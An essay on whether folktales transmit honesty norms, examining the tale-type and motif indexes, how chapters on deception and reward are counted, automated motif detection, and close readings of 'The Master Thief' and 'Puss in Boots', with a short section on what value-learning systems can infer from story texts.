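# Which norms folktales transmit: evidence from tale types, tricksters and rewarded deception

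## How folktales are classified, and what it means for a story to transmit a norm

Folktales are traditional stories that pass from teller to teller, by word of mouth or in print, and change somewhat along the way. People all over the world tell them, and many plots appear in dozens of languages. Folklorists, the scholars who collect and compare these stories, began classifying them in nineteenth-century Europe and have since catalogued many thousands.

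People commonly believe that folktales teach morals by showing children that the liar comes to a bad end and the kind girl to a good one. Scholars have held versions of this belief too. In *The Russian Folktale*, the Russian folklorist Vladimir Propp (2012) named the folktale's "ethical virtues" among the reasons for studying it. Yet he had just illustrated how far a single plot can travel with a story about a fool who swindles his neighbours, makes money from it and watches his rivals drown.

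Traditional tales may teach people to be honest and kind, or they may reward cunning, or reward honesty towards some people and cunning towards others. Individual examples can't settle the question, because there are plenty to support each view. Folklorists have two lists of tales that were compiled without this question in mind, which allow a fairer test.

### Tale type and motif

A tale type is a whole plot that recurs in many recorded versions. Stith Thompson, the American folklorist who did much of the cataloguing, required that a tale type make sense on its own, even if a teller joins it to another tale. A motif is a smaller recurring piece, which can be a character, a background object or custom, or, most often, a single incident. *Finding Trolls Under Bridges* (Yarlott, Ochoa and colleagues, 2022), from a project to build software that spots motifs in news articles, gives Old Man Coyote,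 a god in the stories of the Crow people, as an example of a character, the magic carpet as an example of an object, and the hero's rescue of a princess as an example of an incident.

The whole plot of "Cinderella", for example, is a single tale type, numbered 510A. Its catalogue entry divides the plot into episodes and lists motif numbers for most of them. These numbers come from Thompson's separate motif catalogue, and the letter in each one indicates the chapter.

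| Episode in type 510A | Motif numbers | Chapters |
|---|---|---|
| Stepmother and stepsisters mistreat the girl | S31, L55 | Unnatural Cruelty; Reversal of Fortune |
| Birds help her with an impossible task | B450 | Animals |
| A supernatural being gives her fine clothes | D1050.1, N815 | Magic; Chance and Fate |
| Or a tree on her mother's grave provides them | D815.1, D842.1, E323.2 | Magic; The Dead |
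| A prince falls in love with her | N711.6, N711.4 | Chance and Fate |
| She has to leave the ball early | C761.3 | Tabu |
| On the third evening she loses a shoe | R221, F823.2 | Captives and Fugitives; Marvels |
| The prince will marry the woman whom the shoe fits | H36.1 | Tests |
| The stepsisters cut their feet to fit it | K1911.3.3.1 | Deceptions |

The last row matters for anyone who wants to count morals. The entry's only number from the chapter on deceptions is for the stepsisters, whom a bird exposes. Cinderella also hides who she is when she goes to the ball, but no deception number marks that. The entry has no number from chapter Q, "Rewards and Punishments", although most readers would call a royal wedding a reward. A researcher who searched the entry for those two chapters would find only a deceiver who fails.

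### Who made the catalogues, and for what

The type catalogue began with the Finnish folklorist Antti Aarne, who published a list of fewer than seventy pages in 1910. He worked from Finnish archive material, a Danish collection and the tales of the Brothers Grimm. Scholars at the time wanted to gather every version of a tale, map where people told it and work out where it came from, so they needed a common number for each plot. Thompson translated and enlarged the list in 1928 and enlarged it again in 1961. The German folklorist Hans-Jörg Uther rebuilt it in 2004 and updated it in 2024. It is now called the ATU index, after the three men's initials.

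Aarne arranged the types by genre. *Classifying Tales* (Uther, 2009) lists them as animal tales (1–299), "ordinary" tales (300–1199), and anecdotes and jests (1200–1999). Thompson added formula tales (2000–2399), such as stories that build up by repetition. The ordinary tales include fairy tales, or tales of magic (300–749), and romantic tales, or *novelle* (850–999).

Thompson's other catalogue, the *Motif-Index of Folk-Literature*, came out in six volumes between 1932 and 1936, with a revised edition between 1955 and 1958. Yarlott and colleagues counted 46,248 motifs and sub-motifs in it, from more than 614 collections. It covers myths, ballads, fables, medieval romances and jest books as well as folktales. Thompson sorted the motifs into 23 lettered chapters, from A (mythological motifs) to Z (miscellaneous), including K (deceptions) and Q (rewards and punishments).

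Both works are finding aids and were not designed to measure which behavior tales present as good. Thompson's rule for what counted as a motif would also bias any such measurement. He wanted items with something striking about them and left out commonplace experiences such as eating and sleeping. By that rule, a merchant who sells a worthless whip as a cure for death would qualify, while one who gives correct change would be too commonplace. An index built this way will tend to contain more lies than ordinary truth-telling, regardless of what the tellers thought of either.

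### Faults that distort a count of morals

In a passage that appears in Folklore Fellows' *Classifying folktales*, Thompson acknowledged that a strict title for the type index would limit it to Europe, West Asia and the lands their peoples had settled. The limit persists. Uther writes in *Introduction to the Revised and Supplemented Edition* that the scheme developed around northern European tales and that regional systems work better for Africa, Asia and the Americas. He also calls it a shortcoming that his list of regions and languages often gives small ethnic groups their own entries but leaves a region as large as India undivided. The list's totals of 60 entries for Europe, 75 for Asia, 34 for America and 53 for Africa therefore make its coverage look more balanced than it is. A tally of ATU types that reward cunning would be much stronger evidence about Europe than about humanity as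 a whole.

Even within Europe, the early descriptions relied on a few books. Aarne took titles and summaries from the Grimms because his colleagues knew them, and Thompson kept some of those summaries after other scholars had shown that the Grimms' version was unusual. If the ending is the unusual part, the summary presents an atypical moral as typical of the whole tradition.

Thompson left "thousands of obscene motifs" out of his motif index as beyond the scope of his work, and reserved the empty numbers X700 to X749 in case somebody wished to add them. Uther reports that Thompson also passed over the sexual motifs in an existing index of Italian *novelle* and the anticlerical ones in an index of Spanish exempla, the short illustrative stories that preachers used. Bawdy and anticlerical stories are full of wives who fool husbands and lovers who fool priests, and these deceivers very often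 succeed. Leaving such stories out probably makes the indexed tradition look more respectable than the spoken one.

Aarne's way of dividing tales into types causes a different problem. Propp (1968), in *Morphology of the Folktale*, completed in 1928, objected that Aarne defined a type by a striking incident and ignored how the whole tale fits together. A tale with several striking incidents can therefore qualify for as many as five type numbers. Propp cited a collection of 125 Russian tales whose editor could place 25 only approximately. If a hero shares his bread with a beggar in one episode and robs an ogre by a trick in the next, whether the tale is classified as a story of kindness or of theft may depend on which episode the cataloguer found more striking.

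Propp criticized the customary division of folktales into animal tales, fantastic tales and tales of everyday life. In his best-known example, a man and his partner agree to divide a harvest, and the man takes the heads of the grain and leaves the roots. The partner is a bear in Russia and the devil in western Europe, so the same trick ends up in different classes. Propp saw the same habits of sorting in Aarne's classification. This is a serious problem for a study of norms, because whether a deception is acceptable may depend on who is deceived. Studying this would mean comparing tales that share a trick but have different victims, and a catalogue organized by character scatters those tales.

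Decades later, the American folklorist Alan Dundes made the same complaint, that Aarne should have sorted tales by plot because the same story can have animal or human characters. He also criticised the catalogues for misprints, duplicate entries and what he called "excessive prudery". His most damaging point here dates from 1962, when, according to the Estonian-language article *Kas folklooris on üldse motiive?* ("Are there any motifs in folklore at all?"), he argued that motifs are not adequate units for counting. A motif can be a shoe, a stepmother or an elaborate fraud, so a total has no clear meaning. The size of a chapter is no more reliable as a guide. Uther lists K among the overcrowded chapters and attributes the crowding to how broadly the index describes characters.

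Melville Jacobs went further, doubting that motif analysis had any point. In a 1964 presidential address to American folklorists, he kept referring to the "so-called" motif (Ben-Amos 1980, *The Concept of Motif in Folklore*). Dundes still ranked the two indexes among the most valuable tools in his profession. His position seems sensible, since the catalogues are good for finding tales even though they are a poor basis for counting them.

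Uther's 2004 revision fixed many of the old catalogue's problems. He and his staff rewrote every type description, added more than 250 types, filled gaps for eastern and southern Europe, and dropped most types told by only one ethnic group. The old catalogue described some tales only as "obscene", but the new one describes what happens, so a reader can see who deceived whom. The revision also corrected summaries that had centred on male characters, which matters when the clever character is a woman, and it gave more weight to written sources. Uther explains that until the 1960s folklorists generally assumed oral tales had stayed unchanged for centuries and so showed what ancestors believed, but many of the tales go back to fables, jest books and sermons. The moral of a tale that comes from a sermon may therefore reflect the preacher's views.

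Uther kept the old numbers for compatibility with a century of other catalogues, and kept the genre divisions with them. He also chose not to report how many versions of each tale exist in each region. Compilers have counted by different rules, some including magazine and schoolbook texts, and recent copies from a printed book can inflate the figure. This leaves no reliable way to give widely told tales more weight than rarely told ones.

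Uther writes that a type description can show the structure of a tale but "not its meanings or functions", a limit that no revision could remove.

### Four claims in one sentence

A norm is a shared rule about how people ought to behave. It differs from a habit because others expect people to follow it, so breaking a promise to neighbours makes them angry, while eating supper at midnight only puzzles them. Prosocial norms, such as honesty, sharing or keeping one's word, favour others or the group. Norms often have conditions. For example, villagers may condemn cheating a neighbour but admire cheating a tax collector.

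When people say that stories transmit norms, they may be making any of four claims:

- Depiction: an act that the norm covers takes place in the tale.
- Reward: the plot leaves the person who did it better off.
- Endorsement: the teller approves of the act and wants the audience to approve.
- Adoption: the listener comes to hold the norm, or to act on it.

Punishment and disapproval work the same way, but in the opposite direction. A norm is fully transmitted only when people adopt it, and none of the other claims guarantees that they do.

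The story of the fool whom Propp describes shows how they differ. The fool sets out to sell the hide of a bull he has killed, finds a treasure by chance, and tells his fellow villagers that the money came from the hide. They slaughter their own bulls but can't sell the hides. He sells a pot that supposedly cooks by itself, and a whip or flute that supposedly wakes the dead. Then he drives off somebody else's cattle and says he found them at the bottom of a lake. His envious enemies jump in to look for more, and drown.

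The tale clearly depicts lying, fraud and theft. It also clearly rewards deception, since the fool ends with the money and without his rivals. (His first gain, the treasure, comes by luck, before he lies.) Whether a teller endorses the deception is a separate question. One teller might relish the fool's wit, another might think him a scoundrel and tell the story against the villagers as a warning about envy, and a third might only want a laugh. We could not tell which from the plot, because it hardly varies. According to Propp, people tell the tale from Iceland to Madagascar and from Greenland to Peru, with different tricks but the same outline, and every people gives it "its own specific life and social philosophy".

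The listener may take something different from the tale. A boy who hears it could conclude that lying pays, or he could draw nearly the opposite lesson, that a buyer should distrust a man with a miraculous pot. He could also enjoy the tale without changing how he behaves.

Each claim needs its own evidence. A motif number can establish depiction. Establishing reward requires knowing how the tale ends, so a single motif is seldom enough, and researchers have to read the type description or, better, the recorded versions. Establishing endorsement requires watching tellers at work or asking them what they mean, and establishing adoption requires studying the audience. Many writers on the morals of folktales confidently infer the tellers' beliefs from the plot without these last two kinds of evidence.

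Dundes saw part of this gap in 1968, when he asked in his introduction to Propp's *Morphology* whether the structure of a culture's fairy tales influences how its people behave. He left the question open. He also proposed experiments in which a child would hear the start of an invented tale and finish it. These would show whether children have learned how stories go, but not whether they have adopted the tales' norms, because a child can know that the clever hero tricks the ogre without thinking more highly of trickery.

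### Value learning

The same distinctions apply to machines. In value learning, an AI system infers what people value from data instead of relying on programmers to write the values in by hand. This is appealing because people follow far more unwritten rules than anyone could list. The data might be people's choices or their ratings of a machine's answers. Some researchers have also proposed using stories, which show how characters act in particular situations and what happens as a result. If folktales hold a culture's morals, they seem to be ready-made data for value learning.

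But a machine that reads tales has only the written text. Ashliman (1997), in *Censorship in Folklore*, notes that writing down a performance loses most of the exchange between teller and listener, the shades of voice, and whatever the teller conveyed by gesture. A wink at the fool's expense is evidence of whether the teller endorses the fraud, and it is among the first things lost. The text mostly preserves depiction and reward, so a system that took success in the plot as a sign of approval would read the tale of the fool as a recommendation of fraud.

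Even human readers often cannot tell from the words alone what function a piece of folklore serves. Yarlott and colleagues hired Irish, Jewish and Puerto Rican annotators to judge phrases from their own traditions in news articles. For a mention of the Irish giant Finn McCool, for example, they had to decide whether it evoked the legend's associations, referred to the legend itself, was merely a name, or had no connection with the legend. They judged that only 331 of the first 5,006 phrases, about 7 per cent, evoked such associations. Even after training and with a written guide, agreement between annotators ranged from 0.55 to 0.70, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. The task used news rather than tales and did not ask about morals, but it gives some idea of how much cultural knowledge a reader brings to a plain-looking phrase.

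Written stories sometimes show whether the teller approves of a character's behavior. Fables often end with a stated moral, and narrators comment on their characters. A system also trained on essays, reviews and arguments about right and wrong can draw on those when processing the fool's tale. How much that helps is an empirical question, as is whether the system, as a kind of listener, adopts the story's norm. If it completes the tale correctly, it has learned the plot. To find out whether it has also picked up a norm, researchers have to test what it does outside the story.

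## Deception in Thompson's Motif-Index

Chapter K of the Motif-Index, "Deceptions", runs from K0 to K2399 and covers acts ranging from rigged races to murder. The entries are too mixed for the chapter's length to show that traditional storytellers admired trickery.

### What chapter K contains

The Austrian Academy of Sciences' *Motif Index of German Secular Narratives* sorts medieval romances, epics, fables and comic tales under Thompson's numbers, so its lists show what his headings cover in practice. Most of the examples below are in this index. The race comes from Aarne and Thompson's *The Types of the Folktale* (1973), where it is type 275.

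| Kind of deception | Example | How it ends |
|---|---|---|
| Contests (K0–99) | A crayfish clings to a fox's tail during their race (K11.2) | The crayfish wins |
| Bargains (K100–299) | Dido buys as much land as an ox-hide will cover, then cuts the hide into strips (K185.1) | She gets the site of a city |
| Thefts and cheats (K300–499) | A sexton advises a stingy parson to hang his slaughtered pig outdoors and pretend that somebody stole it (K343.2.1) | The sexton steals it |
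| Escapes (K500–699) | A fox stuck in a well gets a wolf to climb into the other bucket (K651) | The fox goes up and the wolf goes down |
| Captures (K700–799) | Greek soldiers hide in a wooden horse (K754.1) | Troy falls |
| Fatal deceptions (K800–999) | A cat invites hens to a feast (K815.4) | The cat kills them |
| Deceiver in his own trap (K1600–1699) | An ogre plans to kill some visiting children, who swap caps with his own (K1611) | He kills his own children |
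| Shams (K1700–2099) | A wolf pretends to be the mother of some young goats (type 123) | He eats them, and in the Grimms' version later drowns |
| False accusations (K2100–2199) | Potiphar's wife accuses Joseph of assault after he refuses her (K2111) | Joseph goes to prison, but later rises to high office |
| Villains and traitors (K2200–2299) | A wife betrays her husband (K2213) | It varies from tale to tale |

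Other blocks cover seduction, adultery and tricks that humiliate the dupe.

The chapter on deception covers tricks by both heroes and villains, sometimes within a single work. In the *Nibelungenlied*, a German epic from around 1200, the hero Siegfried makes himself invisible and helps King Gunther beat Brünhild at throwing and jumping, so that she has to marry the king. The Austrian Academy of Sciences index lists this under K17 and K18, as contests won by deception. Later Gunther's vassal Hagen finds out by treachery where a weapon can hurt Siegfried (K975), hides Siegfried's own weapons (K818.4) and kills him from behind (K959.4). A tally of K motifs would not distinguish Siegfried's favour to Gunther from Hagen's murder of Siegfried.

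The index also includes failed deceptions, some of them outside the block set aside for them (K1600 to K1699). In one medieval fable, a fox persuades a cock to crow with his eyes shut, and grabs him (K721). The cock then persuades the fox to speak, and escapes from his open mouth (K561.1). The fox loses his dinner to the kind of trick he had just played, but the index lists the fable under captures and escapes. Anyone who counted only K1600 to K1699 to find out how often deceivers fail would miss it.

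### Rewards and punishments

Chapter Q is much shorter and ends at Q599. *Motif-index of folk-literature* (Thompson, 1955) divides it into deeds rewarded, the nature of rewards, deeds punished and kinds of punishment.

In *Systematic quantitative analyses reveal the folk-zoological knowledge embedded in folktales*, Nakawake and Sato (2019) used a search engine built for Thompson's index to make a rough count of the deceptive motifs in each chapter. They got 396 hits in K and 34 in Q. Their figures for the remaining chapters add up to another 1,331 hits, of which 301 are in X, the chapter on humour.

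These counts are search results, not chapter totals. The search returned some odd hits, such as "Why duck quacks" and "Boiling to death", and must have missed much of chapter K, where nearly every entry involves a deception. Even a perfect count would not show that tellers cared more about tricks than about justice. Thompson did not pair each trick in K with a reward or punishment in chapter Q, so most of the tricks are listed without an outcome.

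In chapter Q, Thompson gave "Deceptions punished" its own heading, with entries for treachery, imposture, lying, broken promises, hypocrisy and flattery, and he listed swindlers a little further on. He included no matching heading for rewarded deceptions. The nearest is "Reward for cleverness" (Q91), which has four entries, including a princess given in marriage to a clever thief. A reader who relied on Q alone would conclude that liars in folktales are nearly always punished.

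But Thompson put many of the deceiver's gains elsewhere. Nakawake and Sato found "Liar rewarded by the apes" (J815.1) in the chapter on the wise and the foolish. In this old fable, a flatterer praises the apes and is rewarded, while his truthful companion suffers. Chapter L, "Reversal of Fortune", includes "Cheater as hero" (L114.4) and a pupil who outdoes thieves at stealing (L142.1). The wording of another entry in that chapter, "Poor man surpasses rich" (L143), doesn't mention fraud, but the entry refers to type 1535, in which a cunning poor peasant sells his neighbours worthless wonders and lets them drown, much as Propp's fool does.

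Honest characters are just as scattered. Under "Truth-speaking rewarded" (Q68.1), Thompson cites a single index of Jewish tales, and under "Honesty rewarded" (Q68.2) he cites Finnish-Swedish, Lithuanian and Chinese ones. His references for "Lying (perjury) punished" (Q263) cover Ireland, Greenland, India, Hawaii and several parts of Africa. Perhaps storytellers were keener on punishing liars than on rewarding honest people, or the difference may come from how Thompson labelled the tales. In the fable of the woodsman who drops his axe in the river, Hermes offers him a gold axe and then a silver one, and he admits that neither is his. Most people would call that honesty, but Thompson listed it under moderate requests (Q3.1).

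Q also includes motifs that do not concern prosocial norms. Thompson lists punishments for dancing, Freemasonry and singing worldly songs, and rewards for fearlessness and for enduring pain. Under "Generosity rewarded" he even includes a chieftain whose excessive hospitality leaves him poor (Q42.1.3).

### Counting tricks among the animals

Nakawake and Sato asked whether tales teach people about real animals, rather than about morals. Foragers and herders need to know how wolves behave, and hearing about it is safer than learning from an encounter.

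Nakawake and Sato studied the animal tales in the ATU index. They scanned the printed catalogue, corrected the scan by hand and kept the 382 tale types that had a plot description. The catalogue's editors had already put motif numbers in most of these descriptions, and the researchers sorted the numbers by chapter letter. They counted each number once per tale type and counted different numbers from the same chapter separately.

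K came first. The chapter on the wise and the foolish, J, was second, and B, on animals, was third.

They also counted which animals appear together, leaving out pairs in which one animal merely replaces the other in some regions, as a coyote may replace a fox. The remaining pairs looked a lot like a food chain, with cats and mice, foxes and chickens, and wolves with sheep, goats and pigs. K motifs were relatively common in the 110 types about wild animals and the 72 about wild and domestic animals together, but relatively rare in the 35 types about domestic animals, where J was more prominent. In type 211, for instance, nobody is tricked. A donkey carrying salt goes into the water and comes out with a lighter load, so a second donkey copies him and ends up with a load of wet flour.

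Nakawake and Sato concluded that the tales carry knowledge of predators and prey, and they read the K motifs as a sign of hostility between the animals. This interpretation accounts well for which animals meet but is less convincing about what happens when they do. In type 127A a wolf talks a goat into coming down from a cliff and eats it. In type 126 a sheep pretends to eat wolves and chases one away. Both tales would support the finding about predators and prey, but the second would mislead a child about the danger wolves pose to sheep.

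The fox is also a problem for this account. In the supplement to the study, Nakawake and Sato list it as the most frequent animal in the wild group, with a count of 87, ahead of the wolf at 54 and the bear at 37. In one of the best-known fox stories (K1021), the victim is a wolf or a bear that fishes through the ice with his tail and gets stuck. Foxes don't hunt wolves or bears, so predation can't explain such a pair, though rivalry over food might.

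The data can't show which moral reading is right, whether that cunning pays, that the weak may trick the strong, or that nobody should trust a flatterer, because the researchers recorded the chapter letters and not the endings. Types 127A and 126 both involve deception, but they would suggest opposite answers on whether the weak can outwit the strong. The zoological and moral readings may also both be right about the same tale. A child who hears about the goat on the cliff could learn that wolves eat goats and also that a friendly invitation may be a trap. The second lesson is prudence rather than a prosocial norm, because it protects the listener and doesn't require her to do anything for others.

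This count has the same European bias as the index. Of the 382 types, 77 per cent have recorded versions from northern Europe and 12 per cent from western Africa.

### What a single motif leaves out

K512.2 is the compassionate executioner who brings back a substituted heart. Most people know it from "Snow White", in which the huntsman spares the girl and gives the queen parts of a young boar. The Austrian Academy of Sciences index also has it in versions of the Tristan romance and of the Trojan War. To get from the number to a norm, a researcher would have to fill in at least the following:

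| | "Snow White" | Tristan | Trojan War |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deceiver | A huntsman | Two hired men | The king's servants |
| Dupe | A jealous queen | Isolde, who fears that her maid will reveal a secret | King Priam, who fears a prophecy about his baby son Paris |
| Motive | Pity | Pity | Pity |
| Outcome | The girl lives, and the queen tries again | The maid lives, and Isolde is relieved | Paris grows up, and Troy burns because of him |

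From the motif number alone, a reader can tell that someone ordered a killing and got false proof of it. Recording who deceived whom shows that a servant lied to a superior, so the lie involves a norm of obedience as well as one of honesty. The motive matters because a huntsman who had taken a bribe to spare the girl would have told the same lie.

The three stories differ in their outcomes. In the first two, the lie saves an innocent person and does no obvious harm. In the third, it leads to the loss of a city, and a listener could reasonably decide that the servants should have done as they were told, or that nobody can escape a prophecy. The scoring also depends on whose outcome the researcher records. The huntsman gets nothing for his mercy and drops out of the tale, so a researcher who counted only the deceiver's gains would score "Snow White" as neutral.

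Even a full set of answers would establish only what the plot rewards, not what the teller endorses.

### Automatic motif indexing

Filling in these details by hand for thousands of tales would take years, so automation would help. The first step is getting a machine to recognise motifs. *Automated Motif Indexing on the Arabian Nights* (Alyami and Finlayson, 2026) presents the first computational system for this task.

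They chose the *Arabian Nights* because the folklorist Hasan El-Shamy had already indexed about 5,000 motifs in 207 stories from the book. El-Shamy's page numbers referred to an 1885 translation, so they first matched its pages to a modern translation of about 1.4 million words. They picked 200 motifs, and four annotators judged whether particular sentences expressed them. This produced 58,450 judgements, of which 2,670 were positive. Agreement between the annotators was 0.72 out of a possible 1, but fell to 0.53 when the text expressed the motif indirectly.

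The program was given a motif and one sentence, and had to answer yes or no. The best system was Llama 3.1 with eight billion parameters, a small language model from 2024, fine-tuned on the annotated examples. Tested on motifs it had not seen in training, it scored 0.85 on F1, a measure that combines the share of flagged sentences that are correct with the share of true cases found, where 1 is perfect. It scored 0.90 where the wording was straightforward and 0.72 where it was not. Without fine-tuning or examples, the same model scored 0.74.

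A score of 0.85 is good for a small model, and it is unlikely to be the limit, since the best models of 2026 are far more capable. But the system would probably be less reliable on the original data. Alyami and Finlayson balanced their data so that half of the examples contained the motif, whereas under 5 per cent of the original judgements were positive. If the error rates stayed the same on the original mixture, fewer than one in four of the flagged sentences would contain the motif. A folklorist could still use such a system to find candidates, but would have to check them.

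The 200 motifs include several from chapter K. In one, a girl wins a chess game by distracting her opponent with seductive gestures (K92.4.1). In another, a trickster agrees to sell something for "whatever you may say" and then names an impossible price (K199.2.1). A system that detects these motifs has identified the trick, but not whether the girl was right to play that way or what happened to the trickster.

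Working one sentence at a time makes it harder to study norms, because a lie and its consequences may be many pages apart. The restriction matters much less for Alyami and Finlayson's own purpose, since they estimate that only about 1 per cent of the motif expressions they found need more than one sentence. Their hardest category includes the motif closest to a moral rule, that what you do to others will be done to you (U10.0.1). In the passage that expresses it, a man whips a horse that refuses to move. The horse grows wings, carries him off to a rooftop and knocks out his eye with its tail. The passage is about ten sentences long and uses none of the words in the motif's definition. A model that reads whole tales could connect the whipping to the lost eye, but to measure how well it does so, researchers would need tales in which people had already marked who did what to whom and how it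 turned out.

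## The Master Thief and Puss in Boots: tale types in which the deceiver prospers

In "The Master Thief" (ATU 1525), a thief robs a nobleman who knows he is coming. In "Puss in Boots" (ATU 545B), a cat lies on behalf of a penniless young man until the man has a castle and a princess. Neither deceiver suffers much for his lies, so anyone who thinks folktales teach honesty has to explain these tales. Both are well known and short enough for a reader to mark up by hand, noting each trick, its victim and its result.

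### Three thefts to order

In the Brothers Grimm's *The Master-Thief* (Standard Ebooks), a rich stranger stops at a poor couple's house and asks for a plate of potatoes. He turns out to be their son, who ran away years before and has become a master thief. He assures them that he takes only from the rich and would rather give to the poor than rob them. His father answers that a thief is still a thief and that it will end badly. The son then visits the local count, his godfather, and tells him what he does for a living. The count sets him three tasks and threatens to hang him if he fails.

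| Task | Deceit | Dupe | Harm | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steal the count's horse | He dresses as an old woman and sells drugged wine | The soldiers on guard | They sleep through the theft and look foolish | The count laughs and lets him continue |
| Steal the sheet from the count's bed and the countess's ring | He holds a hanged man's corpse up to the window for the count to shoot, then imitates the count's voice while the count is out burying it | The count and countess | The count believes he has killed his godson | The count admits that he is clever |
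| Steal the parson and clerk from the church | He poses as Saint Peter on the Last Day and offers to carry people to heaven in his sack | The parson and clerk | He drags them down steps and through puddles, and shuts them in the pigeon house | He wins the wager and keeps his life |

The thief mostly hurts people's dignity. He brings back the horse, the sheet and the ring, and the count lets the two men out of the sack. But the thief doesn't gain much. He was already rich when the story began, and the count orders him to leave the country and threatens to hang him if he returns. He says goodbye to his parents, and nobody hears of him again.

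Other tellers kept the tasks and changed the ending. In the Norwegian version, which Dasent translated into English in *Popular Tales from the Norse*, the thief competes for an official's daughter and wins her. Xpress English, a site for language learners, draws the moral that crime pays if you are very good at it. In Joseph Jacobs's version, which University of Colorado's *The Master Thief* summarises, the lord leaves the thief to live in peace. In a Russian version, according to University of Colorado's *The Thief*, the thief sells the landowner's horse and spends the money on drink and gambling, and the landowner tells him to go to the Devil. All these versions belong to subtype 1525A, "Tasks for a Thief", whose tales share a skilled thief but differ in whether he ends up with a bride, a pardon or a sentence of exile.

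### A cat with a plan

Perrault's *The Master Cat; or, Puss in Boots*, published in French in 1697, begins with a miller who leaves his mill to his eldest son, his donkey to the second and his cat to the youngest. The youngest expects to starve once he has eaten the cat and made a muff from its skin. The cat asks him for a bag and a pair of boots.

| Step | Deceit | Dupe | Harm | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
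| The gifts | The cat catches game by playing dead or hiding, and gives it to the king in the name of the "Marquis of Carabas" | The animals and the king | The animals die | The king's thanks and a tip |
| The river | He hides his master's clothes while his master bathes, then shouts that the marquis is drowning and that thieves have robbed him | The king | The king parts with one of his best suits | The suit, a seat in the royal coach and the princess's love |
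| The fields | He threatens to make mincemeat of the mowers and reapers unless they say the land is the marquis's | The king | The labourers are terrified | The king thinks the marquis is rich |
| The castle | He persuades the ogre who really owns the land to turn into a mouse | The ogre | The cat eats him | The castle and its lands |
| The wedding | The miller's son keeps up the pretence | The king and the princess | She marries a man with an invented title | He joins the royal family, and the cat becomes a great lord |

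The miller's son is less innocent than he seems, because he goes along with the cat's deception. When the king admires the meadow, the son remarks that it never fails to yield a good harvest.

Ashliman's *Puss in Boots* (2016) puts two older Italian versions beside Perrault's. In one, by Giovanni Francesco Straparola, the hero, Costantino, has a cat who is a fairy in disguise. She tells herdsmen and castle guards that an army is coming and that they will be safe if they claim to serve Costantino. The castle's owner, a brave soldier, has gone to fetch his new wife and dies in an accident on the road. Costantino keeps the castle and later becomes king.

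In Giambattista Basile's version, the cat invents an estate for her master, Gagliuso, and the king gives Gagliuso his daughter and a large dowry. Gagliuso buys real land with his new riches and promises the cat a golden coffin when she dies. She tests him by pretending to be dead, and hears him tell his wife to take the cat by the leg and throw her out of the window. The cat curses him and leaves for good.

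### What would make the endings deserved?

Cleverness alone does not explain who is rewarded in these tales. The count judges the thief only on skill, and the thief takes pride in stealing only what requires cunning. Yet his skill earns him only his life and an order to leave, while the Norwegian thief gets a wife for similar tricks. In "Puss in Boots", the cat has all the ideas, but the miller's son, who contributes little, marries the princess. Basile's cat is as clever as Perrault's and ends up with nothing. Straparola's hero gets his castle through a stranger's accident that his cat did nothing to cause.

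The thief's excuse is that the rich are fair game. That covers the count and Perrault's ogre, the richest ogre ever known, but not the soldiers or the parish clerk. The Norwegian thief is even less selective about his victims. Early in his career, he steals an ox by hanging from a tree with the rope under his arms, so that the man leading the animal will take him for a suicide. Later he bullies his own father into asking for the girl's hand on his behalf. "Puss in Boots" also shows little hostility to rank. The king, its most powerful character, loses only a suit of clothes, and the hero's reward is to become his son-in-law. Apart from the ogre, the people with most to fear from the cat are labourers.

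The versions of "Puss in Boots" suggest a limit on whom a hero may rob. The hero needs an estate to match the lie, and each author provides one without having him or the cat seize it from a decent living owner. In Straparola's version the owner dies by accident, in Basile's the hero buys land, and in Perrault's the owner is a man-eating monster. Straparola leaves the owner's widow waiting for her husband and gives her no say in who takes the estate. None of the three takes similar care to justify the cat's lies to the king. Three authors writing for print are limited evidence, but the pattern is what one would expect if they thought their readers would forgive fraud more easily than robbery.

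Loyalty might excuse the cat, who lies for his master's benefit, but not the thief, who has no master and spends the story outwitting his godfather. Even the cat's motives are mixed. Perrault's cat has just heard his master talk about eating him, and Straparola's cat promises to provide for herself as well as Costantino. Basile's ending also fits poorly with a lesson that loyal lies deserve a reward, because the loyal liar is the one who suffers.

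The tales may also teach no rule, and people may tell them just for fun. The Russian thief's story, which ends with an empty purse and a curse, reads like a joke. But some tellers plainly did want to make a moral point, and chose a subject other than lying. In the Grimms' version, the father is planting trees when he and his visitor compare his runaway son to a crooked tree that nobody tied to a post while it was young, which is a lesson for parents. Basile's cat gives a long speech against ingratitude and never mentions the lies she told. So "no rule about honesty" describes these versions better than "no rule", and none of the other three candidates fits both tales.

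### The morals Perrault printed

Perrault added two morals to the end of the story. In the first, he concedes that a large inheritance is a great advantage but holds that diligence and ingenuity are worth more. This fits the cat but fits the miller's son badly, since he shows neither quality and owes his whole fortune to the cat he inherited. Perrault's French word *industrie* could mean skill or dexterity in his day as well as hard work, which brings the moral closer to what the cat does. Even in that sense, the moral presents fraud, threats and a killing as respectable skills.

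In the second moral, Perrault observes that if a miller's son can win a princess so quickly, his clothes, looks and youth must have something to do with it. This fits the scene at the river, where the king's suit makes the young man look striking, but it leaves out how he got the suit and that the king offers the marriage after seeing the estate and drinking five or six glasses of wine. The verse translation that Ashliman prints replaces Perrault's dry remark with an assurance that the humblest need not despair of success. A reader could therefore find the story mocking of courtly love or encouraging, depending on the translation.

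Neither moral addresses whether the cat should have lied, which some later readers saw as an omission. *A Summary and Analysis of the ‘Puss in Boots’ Fairy Tale* (Tearle, 2017) quotes the illustrator George Cruikshank, who objected to "a system of imposture being rewarded by the greatest worldly advantages".

### Justice without good conduct

Perrault wrote in a preface that his tales always reward virtue and punish vice, and that children who hear them will want to be like the characters who end up happy. The literary scholar Jolles (1968), in *Einfache Formen* ("Simple Forms", first published in 1930), tested this claim on "Puss in Boots" and found that it failed. The miller's son is obedient, since he does whatever the cat tells him, but nothing shows that he is decent, patient or hard-working. The cat lies and cheats throughout, makes other people lie, and finally eats someone who has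 done him little or no harm.

Yet Jolles thought that readers find the ending satisfying and don't see the cat as immoral. He explained this by distinguishing two kinds of judgement. Philosophical ethics, as Kant described it, addresses the question "What must I do?" and is used to judge actions. Readers of fairy tales judge events instead, according to their sense of "How must things go in the world?" Jolles called this naive morality, using "naive" to describe an immediate feeling, not as an insult.

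In "Puss in Boots", the sense of unfairness starts with the will, which leaves one son a mill, one a donkey and the youngest an apparently worthless cat. Nobody has done wrong, since neither the father is portrayed as wicked nor the brothers as worse than the youngest, but the listener still wants somebody to put the division right. The cat does so, and carries on until the youngest is as far ahead of his brothers as he was once behind. On this view, the ogre must be removed because he stands in the way, and his treasure was never properly his but belongs to the son who received too little at the start.

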